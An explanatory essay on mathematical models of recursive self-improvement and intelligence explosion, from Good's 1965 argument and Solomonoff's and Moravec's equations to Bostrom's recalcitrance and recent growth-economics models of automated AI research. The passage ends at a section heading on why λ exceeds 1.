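# What mathematical models of recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion can tell us

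## What is a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI in the research that produces better AI. The term applies whether people do most of that research or none of it, and whether or not progress speeds up. An intelligence explosion happens if progress does speed up and its results keep speeding it up further. The idea dates from the 1960s. Computer scientists since the 1980s, and economists more recently, have used equations to work out what conditions would lead to an intelligence explosion and how quickly it would happen.

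For a long time, there was no machine that the equations could describe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, for example, the reported share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

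### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its builders had. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

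The argument relies on the step repeating, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes: the second machine designs a third, the third a fourth. Good gives a reason to think that each machine can be better than its maker. He gives no figure for how much better, or for how long each design takes, and his conclusion needs both. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and then comes one at 117.5, each gain half the last. Every machine in the series improves on its maker, and the series never gets to 120. (Or suppose the gains hold up but each design takes thirty years.)

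Good did not claim to know what the later machines would be like. He wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already explained "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. He did not mean anything infinite. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought a ceiling unlikely.

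Many people have since doubted that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) asks how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round therefore determines whether the reaction grows, and the time per round has an enormous effect on how fast. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the chain reaction isn't evidence about how minds behave. The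 physicists in Chicago also knew both numbers for their pile, while nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI.

### A quantity, a rule and a loop

A mathematical model of an intelligence explosion needs a quantity for how good the AI is, usually written A, and a rule for how fast A rises at any moment, written dA/dt. The rule must also contain a feedback loop, meaning that dA/dt depends on A itself. If a fixed team of people made all the improvements at a steady pace, dA/dt would be constant and A would rise in a straight line. The loop appears once AI does some of the work. In the version that Chan and colleagues describe, better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better AI.

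What A measures varies from model to model, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal. For the moment let it stand for the capability of AI in general. The simplest rule with a loop in it is then

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the tempo and p, the growth exponent, sets the strength of the loop. If A doubles, the speed of progress goes up by a factor of 2^p: about 1.4 times when p is 0.5, twice when p is 1, four times when p is 2. (Ord calls this exponent r, a letter that other authors use for something else.)

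The solution depends on p. If k = 1 and A starts at 1, it is A = (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, A = e^t for p = 1, and A = 1/(1 − t) for p = 2.

| Time t | A when p = 0.5 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |

All three start at the same value with the same growth rate, and at t = 0.1 an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell them apart. By t = 0.99, one is far ahead of the other two.

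Economists call p an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the elasticity of a power function like this one equals its exponent. So p is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to A, and when A is one per cent higher, progress is about p per cent faster.

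The threshold p = 1 matters because the percentage growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals kA^(p−1), which falls as A rises if p is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out", which fits the percentage rate but can mislead about A itself. With p = 0.5, A never stops growing and gains more in each unit of time than in the last, reaching 100 at t = 18. At p = 1, the percentage rate is constant, so growth is exponential and A reaches 100 at about t = 4.6. Economists call this case a knife-edge because the slightest change in p makes growth slower or faster than exponential.

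When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises without bound as A rises. With p = 2, the rate is 100% per unit of time at the start and 1,000% when A reaches 10. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes any exponential.

With p = 2 something stranger happens as well. The first doubling of A, from 1 to 2, takes half a unit of time. Progress is now four times as fast, and the next doubling, from 2 to 4, takes a quarter. The one after takes an eighth. These times add up to 1, so that infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, and at t = 1 the equation has no finite value to give. Such a date is a finite-time singularity. Any p above 1 produces one. With A starting at 1 it falls at

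t* = 1 / ((p − 1)k)

so a p only a little above 1 pushes the date far off without removing it. (Other rules can give super-exponential growth with no singularity, as Ord shows. The equation with A^p cannot.)

This analysis assumes an equation in which p is the same at every level of A. Measuring p over the range AI has covered so far does not establish that p will stay the same at higher levels.

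### What modellers make of the infinity

Hardly any modeller thinks that A will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Modellers usually expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*. Among the reasons Chan and colleagues give are that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. They add that economists have checked equations of this family against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates these models predict. Physicists similarly treat a singularity in a model as a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over by that point.

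The equation can still be useful. Exponential growth in a population also ends, usually by leveling off in an S-shaped curve, but the exponential still describes the early part well. In the p = 2 example, if something stops growth at A = 1,000, the equation will have held for 99.9% of the time to its singularity and across a thousandfold improvement. If growth stops at A = 2, it will barely have diverged from an exponential. The practical meaning of a singularity therefore depends on where the model fails, which cannot be determined from the equation.

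The best-known prediction of a singularity on a specific date concerns world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve of the p = 2 kind to two thousand years of population data and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now a month away, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the population is still finite. When *Doomsday* came out, Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation as an illustration.

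### Conditional results, estimates and forecasts

The subtitle of the 1960 article was a conditional claim that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had. In 1962 the same three authors published an article in *Science* that the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Readers of AI models also need to distinguish projections from forecasts.

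A conditional result is a mathematical statement, such as that growth is super-exponential if this equation holds and p is above 1. Its truth doesn't depend on facts about the world. An estimate is a claim that p, or some other parameter, has roughly a certain value in the world, and it is as reliable as the data behind it. A forecast states what will happen and when. It requires a conditional result, an estimate, and a judgement that the equation will continue to hold and that nothing outside it will interfere.

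Chan and colleagues offer all three within a few pages. Their equation is based on the economist Charles Jones's model of growth. Once AI does all the research, it reduces to the equation above, with A now standing for the quality of AI software, which gives the conditional result. For the estimate, they average figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill drew from the history of three fields of AI research, and get p = 1.39. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval also includes values that would put p below 1.

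With p at 1.39, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, and find that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Li and colleagues calculate that, with the same inputs, A becomes infinite at 19 months, only about two months later. Reaching the tenfold speedup also requires A to rise more than 350-fold while p stays constant.

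Seventeen months from when? The clock starts on the day AI takes over all of the research, and the equation is silent about that day. For something like a date one has to go to another part of the article, where the authors mention tentative extrapolations that AI will manage research projects of several months by mid-2028. Those come from a trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete, and have nothing to do with p. A reader who joins the two and concludes that progress will be ten times faster by the end of 2029 has made a forecast that Chan and colleagues do not make. (Li and colleagues, for their part, state outright that their numbers are not empirical forecasts.)

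Good also kept his forecasts separate from his argument. In 1962 he offered 1978 as his guess, "for what it is worth". Later, in a sentence that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which neither weakens nor strengthens his argument about what such a machine could do.

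### Automation, acceleration and infinite growth

"AI will improve itself" can mean several things, and people often switch between them without noticing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three of them.

Full automation of AI research becomes possible when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up without extra people, extra computing power for training, or growth in anything else from outside the loop. They reserve the third term, "intelligence explosion", for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a stricter use than most.

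Full automation of AI research is neither sufficient nor necessary for acceleration. A laboratory with no human researchers can have p = 0.5, in which case its percentage growth rate falls because each improvement makes the next one harder to find by more than it adds to the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example of inferring acceleration from automation. If a fixed number of people stay on and AI helps them enough, the elasticity for the whole loop can exceed 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, that would require each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the present effect at about 9% and think it has been rising.

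Accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity, though it is easy to assume that it does. In the p = 2 example, suppose p drops to 1 when A reaches 10. A then grows exponentially, at ten times its initial percentage rate. Progress has sped up tenfold through its own results, but there is no singularity. Cunningham and colleagues think elasticities will probably shift in this way as some inputs run short, and they would regard even temporary self-sustaining acceleration as notable.

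Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than this, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They say in a note that an explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, but their definition may not require it. Ord describes a case in which AI gives research a one-time, permanent tenfold speedup, so that a decade of progress arrives every year but the shape of the curve doesn't change. That would pack years of progress into months without continuing acceleration, and Ord thinks it would bring many of the same dangers.

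## What did the early models assume, and where did their explosions come from?

Twenty years after Good's article, Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) quantified the feedback. The cost of computing had been halving about every four years, which Solomonoff credited to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that if AI systems doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years.

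His model tracks two quantities. The size of the research community, human and artificial together, is c, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. They obey two rules:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, so the cheaper computing gets, the faster the community grows. The second rule makes the percentage growth rate of x proportional to the number of researchers. A community fixed at 1 has to double x every four years, which sets A at 0.173. Combining the two rules gives

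dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent p is close to 2 and c goes to infinity in a finite time. With R = 1, which is enough money to buy a second research community in a year at the starting price, Solomonoff calculates that this happens after 4.62 years. With R = 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and with R = 0.01 it takes 21.51. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

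Like most later modellers, Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before the singularity. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the R = 0.1 case. In his equation, the community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. It reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the singularity, so the equation would have to hold until then.

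His assumption that cost would keep falling steadily had historical support, since it had fallen as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. About technologies nobody had yet discovered, he wrote that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The singularity comes from another assumption, for which he offered no data: that twice as many researchers produce twice the percentage growth rate, however advanced computers already are.

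### Moore's law applied to itself

A simpler version of the argument, without equations, comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). It assumes that computing speed doubles for every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, they run at the speed of the computers they design, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion because the systems get faster but not smarter. Yudkowsky later dropped the argument. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* works through the same sum with 18-month doublings, which add up to 36 months, and calls it naive. It keeps only the qualitative claim that chips would improve faster than they do now if the engineers themselves ran on chips.

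The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the idea as a differential equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that V = e^W, where W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed, so each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people work without help from computers, W grows at a constant rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V², and the growth exponent is again 2.

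The exponents match because all these models start from exponential progress, which has p = 1, and treat it as the output of a workforce of constant size. They then make the workforce grow in proportion to the thing it improves, which raises p to 2.

Moravec justified V = e^W by arguing that improvements multiply. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation needed for a result, a better chip layout might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would give a factor of eight. But he also thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^√W, and still got a singularity.

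In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) examined how weak the feedback can get before the singularity disappears. He started from the fact that any fixed exponent above 1 still produces a singularity, however distant.

Doublings that keep getting shorter are not enough by themselves, however. Moravec also solved

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

Here the later doubling times shrink roughly as 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, and so on. That series has no finite sum, so x never becomes infinite, though by t = 3 it has reached about 190 million, while an ordinary exponential starting at the same rate has reached 20. If the logarithm is squared, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/100, 1/121, 1/144, and so on. That series has a finite sum, so x becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether growth is very fast or infinite therefore depends on a detail of the equation that nobody could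 measure.

Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of doubly exponential curve in his debate with Moravec, according to Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Sandberg surveyed well over a dozen models, including models of cities, populations and whole economies. His most solid finding was that even small increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, can produce radical growth. He also found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", meaning an explosion in which machines get smarter, as opposed to faster or more numerous. He thought that modelling this might be the hardest problem in the field, because it seems to require some understanding of minds beyond the human level.

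### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers addressed that gap with an argument in numbered steps. Suppose people build a system more intelligent than themselves by some ratio, say 1.1. His key premise, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The new system can then build one more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations at 10% each.

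The argument includes no assumption about how long each generation takes. If intelligence grows by a fixed ratio per generation, growth is exponential when every generation takes equally long, and reaches infinity in finite time only if the generations get shorter. Chalmers separately assumes that AI systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. In his most extreme example, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, and infinitely many generations fit into four years, though he adds that the laws of physics would not allow this.

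To support the premise, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their ability to design things is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone invents. But the premise is about how much an improved designer improves the next designer, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing. In 2010 there was no example of such an improvement to study. Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for the premise, on an intuitive measure of intelligence, and concedes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

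Chalmers describes several structural obstacles that an opponent of the argument could raise. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. He considers shrinking gains the most serious of these. There could also be a correlation obstacle if the ability that grows explosively, such as programming, brings little improvement in science or in making peace.

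Even without these obstacles, systems that could build better successors might not do it. War or a shortage of energy or money might stop them. People might forbid it, or the AI systems might decide that successors are not in their interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is unwillingness or deliberate prevention, neither of which is included in the equations in this section.

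### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky quotes Sandberg's complaint and treats the missing model as an open problem. He calls the quantity such a model needs "returns on cognitive reinvestment", where the reinvestment can go into bigger hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He looks for past cases in which effort put into cognition brought a measurable return, but does not offer an equation for those returns.

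The cases support different conclusions. A chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. If all thinking worked like that, an AI that reinvested its gains would soon stop making much progress. He thinks human evolution shows a different pattern. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each step in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

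Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value for survival, or extra brain tissue added little thinking, evolution would have kept the smaller brain and used the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, but he admits that this is very weak evidence of how much more.

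One objection is that selection on brains may have become far stronger once early humans competed mainly by outwitting each other, so improvements could have become harder even though the pace stayed steady. Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure almost certainly rose, and says that the record would then fit merely linear returns, but he does not think it can fit sharply diminishing ones. A mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 94% of such mutations die out first. If the benefit per mutation had shrunk very far, human evolution would have nearly stopped.

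Linear returns would not produce a singularity, though. Under constant pressure from natural selection, they mean that intelligence rises in a straight line. If the AI's own intelligence supplies the pressure instead, in proportion to its level, then dI/dt = kI, which is ordinary exponential growth. Faster growth requires returns that are better than linear, or an ability to design minds that rises faster than intelligence does.

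Yudkowsky has some grounds for expecting design ability to rise steeply. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, which no chimpanzee can do at all and which natural selection needs an enormous number of generations to do. Even so, the fossil record covers only what an outside process achieved by working on brains. It contains no case of a brain redesigning itself, so the step that turns a steady climb into an explosion is still Yudkowsky's judgement. (An exponential with a doubling time of a week would, of course, be quite enough for most of what worries him.)

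### Bostrom's fraction and Benthall's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the whole question into one fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is Bostrom's word for how hard the system is to improve. On its own, the equation can hardly be false, because nobody has a separate way to measure recalcitrance, so one can always pick a value that makes the two sides equal. It becomes a model when someone specifies how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as intelligence, I, increases.

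If people do all the work at a constant level and recalcitrance is also constant, I rises in a straight line. In the table below, the system instead does all the work of improving itself, so optimisation power equals I, and I starts at 1 with a recalcitrance of one year. The numbers are only illustrative.

| As I rises, recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
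| rises in proportion to I | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| rises as the square root of I | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| stays the same | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

The variable I becomes infinite only in the bottom row, after 12 months. So on these assumptions, a singularity requires the system to get easier to improve as it gets smarter. Solomonoff and Moravec had assumed this, though not in these terms. If a constant workforce produces exponential growth, the same effort adds more each year, so recalcitrance must be falling.

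Sebastian Benthall argued instead, in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), that recalcitrance rises as a system improves its own software. In his account, intelligence depends on prediction, and a system's data and hardware limit how well it can predict. Rewriting the software does not raise that limit, so further improvement gets harder as the software approaches it.

A defender of Bostrom can accept that there is a limit but argue that it may be far away, as the history of chess programs suggests. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion operations a second, so better software added some 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power. A system could also rent more hardware, and Yudkowsky expects it would.

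These replies deal with hardware better than with data. A chess program can produce as many games as it needs by playing against itself. But a system that must predict how a new material behaves, or what people will do, has to wait for observations at some point, and if they come slowly, recalcitrance may well rise as Benthall describes. His argument therefore seems strongest for knowledge of the outside world and weakest for problems that a computer can check by itself, including much of programming.

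Like Benthall, Thorstad (2022) doubts the growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he calls them scientifically implausible and finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom defends them well enough.

### How to remove each explosion

Solomonoff's singularity disappears if research gets harder quickly enough. If each doubling of computing power per dollar takes twice as much research as the one before, his second rule becomes dx/dt = Ac, and both c and x grow exponentially. The same change stops the doubling times from shrinking from two years to one year to six months. The AI systems work twice as fast, but each job is twice as long, so every doubling takes two years. Moravec's singularity disappears if speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W) rather than exponential in it (V = e^W). In Bostrom's equation, with optimisation power proportional to I, the singularity disappears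 if recalcitrance doesn't fall.

Growth is still exponential under all of these changes. Chalmers's argument fails more completely if each gain is half the last. In his own example of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

Modellers can also choose equations that exclude an explosion because they dislike that result. Sandberg found that economists tended to do this when modelling the growth of knowledge. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for example, required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge A grows according to dA/dt = kA^p, only p = 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that no such model has to hold for all time, so a singularity in the far future or the distant past is no reason to reject it for the years in between.

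There is some evidence, at least for computer chips, about how fast the difficulty rose. Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on successive generations of processors. The workforce behind Moore's law was therefore not constant, and Solomonoff's second rule is wrong as he wrote it. But Intel's spending doubled more slowly than the computing power of its chips. Carl Shulman, whom Yudkowsky cites, observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it would if its workforce had grown as fast as that computing power. By this rough measure, each doubling took more research than the last, but less than the twice as much needed to remove the singularity. With that correction, Solomonoff's model still explodes, but later, provided that the chip trend continues. One part of that trend, the growth in the speed of a single processor, had already broken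 down in 2004.

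## How do the models built on growth economics work?

Research that gets harder as technology advances, which Solomonoff left out of his model, has been part of growth economics for decades. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put it into an equation for the technology of a whole economy. In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when the number of researchers rises by one per cent. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 62% faster.

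β (beta) is how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is 0, a constant team produces exponential growth. (Solomonoff's rule for computing power is this case, with λ = 1.) If β is 1, a constant team adds the same amount to A every year, and if β is above 1 it adds less each year than the year before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β

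With a fixed number of researchers, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom rises, so percentage growth slows for any β above 0. If β is 1 and the team doubles A in 10 years, the next doubling takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40.

Yet economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century. The equation allows for this if the number of researchers grows fast enough for L^λ to keep up with A^β. In percentage terms, A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. If λ/β is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 6% a year. Ord reports that Jones suggested better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which in turn kept technology growing. So the economy already had a feedback loop that ran through the birth rate.

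The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio r, and most of the argument about a software intelligence explosion is about its size.

### Replacing the researchers

The recent models make one change to this picture. They let A stand for software efficiency, meaning the amount of work that AI gets out of a given amount of computing, and they let AI do all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research, then

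L = CA

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the simple equation dA/dt = kA^p again, where k = δC^λ and the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each time A doubles, the workforce also doubles, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining improvements become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The percentage growth rate therefore rises when λ is greater than β. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution, but without the β.

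Ord's r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, so confusing them doesn't change whether there is an explosion, but it can badly distort the predicted speed. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Using 2 as the exponent would imply that each doubling of A takes half as long as the last, when it really takes 81% as long.

The ratio alone doesn't fix the speed either. Since p − 1 is now λ − β, the earlier formula for the date of the singularity becomes

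t* = 1 / ((λ − β) × the initial growth rate)

so the date depends on the difference between λ and β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same ratio as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but from the same starting growth rate the second takes twice as long to blow up.

### Starting from full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built a model around this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The model starts when AI systems can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. From then on, it holds hardware fixed, so any acceleration must come from software. Eth and Davidson don't expect hardware to stay fixed in reality, and they think its growth would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

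Full automation has two separate effects in the model. The first is a jump in the size of the workforce, which raises k in the equation. This makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that a developer with enough computing power to train a leading system could use that power to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. They guess that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. The jump would be much smaller at first if an AI system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, because ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

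Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1, r is exactly λ/β. For other values of λ, the two match as long as research effort has been growing at a steady percentage rate. The table shows what the definition implies when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The workforce doubles whenever the software does, so it is 1, 2 and 4 in every row.

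| r | Research needed for the first three doublings | Time for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 16 | 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 2 | 1, 1.4, 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 months |

Research gets harder in all three rows. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. In the top row, the feedback gradually dies out.

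Eth and Davidson give a few reasons to expect each doubling of research to bring the same number of doublings in software. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so each further idea takes more work. An idea also tends to improve software by a proportion, such as doubling its efficiency, whatever level it starts from. And if a field has many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in work solves roughly as many new problems as the last. There is also evidence from data. The cost of transistors and solar panels fell smoothly for decades as cumulative production rose, and software efficiency has grown roughly exponentially along with the number of AI researchers.

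The data support this relationship less strongly than they appear to. Most of them come from production, where workers learn by doing, rather than from research. Any two quantities that both grow exponentially will also fit this relationship, whether or not one causes the other. Eth and Davidson accept that the pattern could be an artefact and list it among the assumptions that could turn their whole analysis "on its head".

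The value of r also can't stay constant forever. It must be zero once software reaches the limit of what it can do with fixed hardware, because more research would no longer help. The model produces an explosion only while r is above 1, so the outcome also depends on how far away that limit is. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assumes that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after full automation. It then runs a simulation with parameter values drawn at random from ranges like this one.

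### The calculation by Chan and colleagues

The supplement to the September 2026 article by Chan and colleagues uses Jones's equation but replaces L with E, which stands for effective research labour. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The supplement considers two ways better software could raise E. If software needs less computing power to run, the same computers can run more AI researchers, and E rises in proportion to A. If software instead needs less computing power to train, developers can train more capable AI researchers on the same computers. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises E in proportion to A, but they call the assumption potentially questionable.

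The distinction between training efficiency and running efficiency matters because the available figures for r measure training efficiency. Eth and Davidson explain how the two can improve at different rates. If a new technique gives the same performance from a model half the size, the model takes half as much compute to run. According to a well-known result from DeepMind, it also needs only half the training data, so it takes a quarter as much compute to train. If all progress were like this, the number of AI researchers would rise only with the square root of training efficiency.

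Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allow for such cases by making the workforce proportional to A^c, with c unspecified. The exponent is then 1 + cλ − β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, c has to be at least about 0.72 for an explosion. If the workforce is proportional to the square root of A, c is 0.5 and the exponent drops to 0.69. Eth and Davidson expect the efficiency of running and training to improve at about the same rate overall, since some techniques reduce only the compute needed for running. If they are right, c is close to 1, but they have not measured it.

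When c equals 1, the exponent is the 1.39 given earlier, which matches r only because β is so close to 1. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which corresponds to an initial growth rate of 15.4% a month. With that rate, Li and colleagues calculate that A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The equation gives the following path.

| Software efficiency compared with the start | Months since full automation | Time for the next doubling |
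|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9 months |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.0 months |
| 8 | 9.2 | 1.8 months |
| 32 | 12.3 | 1.0 month |
| 1,024 | 15.5 | 8 days |
| About 1 million | 16.6 | 13 hours |

If growth starts at 15.4% a month, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, because growth speeds up during the doubling, and the tenfold speedup comes after 15 months. The earlier figures, 17 months for the tenfold speedup and 19 for the singularity, assume instead that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In a third reading, software starts at a pace that would add 100% of its initial value in 4.5 months, and Li and colleagues then get a singularity after 11.5 months. The singularity date can therefore shift by more than seven months depending on how "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is read, even with the same data.

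The supplement leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, as well as the time it takes to train a model. Large training runs can currently last three months or more, but in the table, every software doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months.

The calculation of the 17 months also has a stranger omission: it begins at today's pace, ignoring the jump in workforce at the start. In the same supplement, Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher a day. That makes a workforce of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

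If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, Jones's equation with λ = 1.40 would make progress about 400,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take half a minute. Ho and Whitfill attribute this implausible result to the equation having no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. They remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some ideas have to come after others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the present level of software limits how much a sudden rise in research can achieve. Ho and Whitfill think this solves the problem but makes the parameters harder to estimate.

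The jump and the feedback loop rely on the same λ. If 1.40 is far too high for a workforce that grows 10,000-fold at once, it may also be too high for one that grows 1,000-fold in 15.5 months, as in the table. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour.

### Why is λ above 1?

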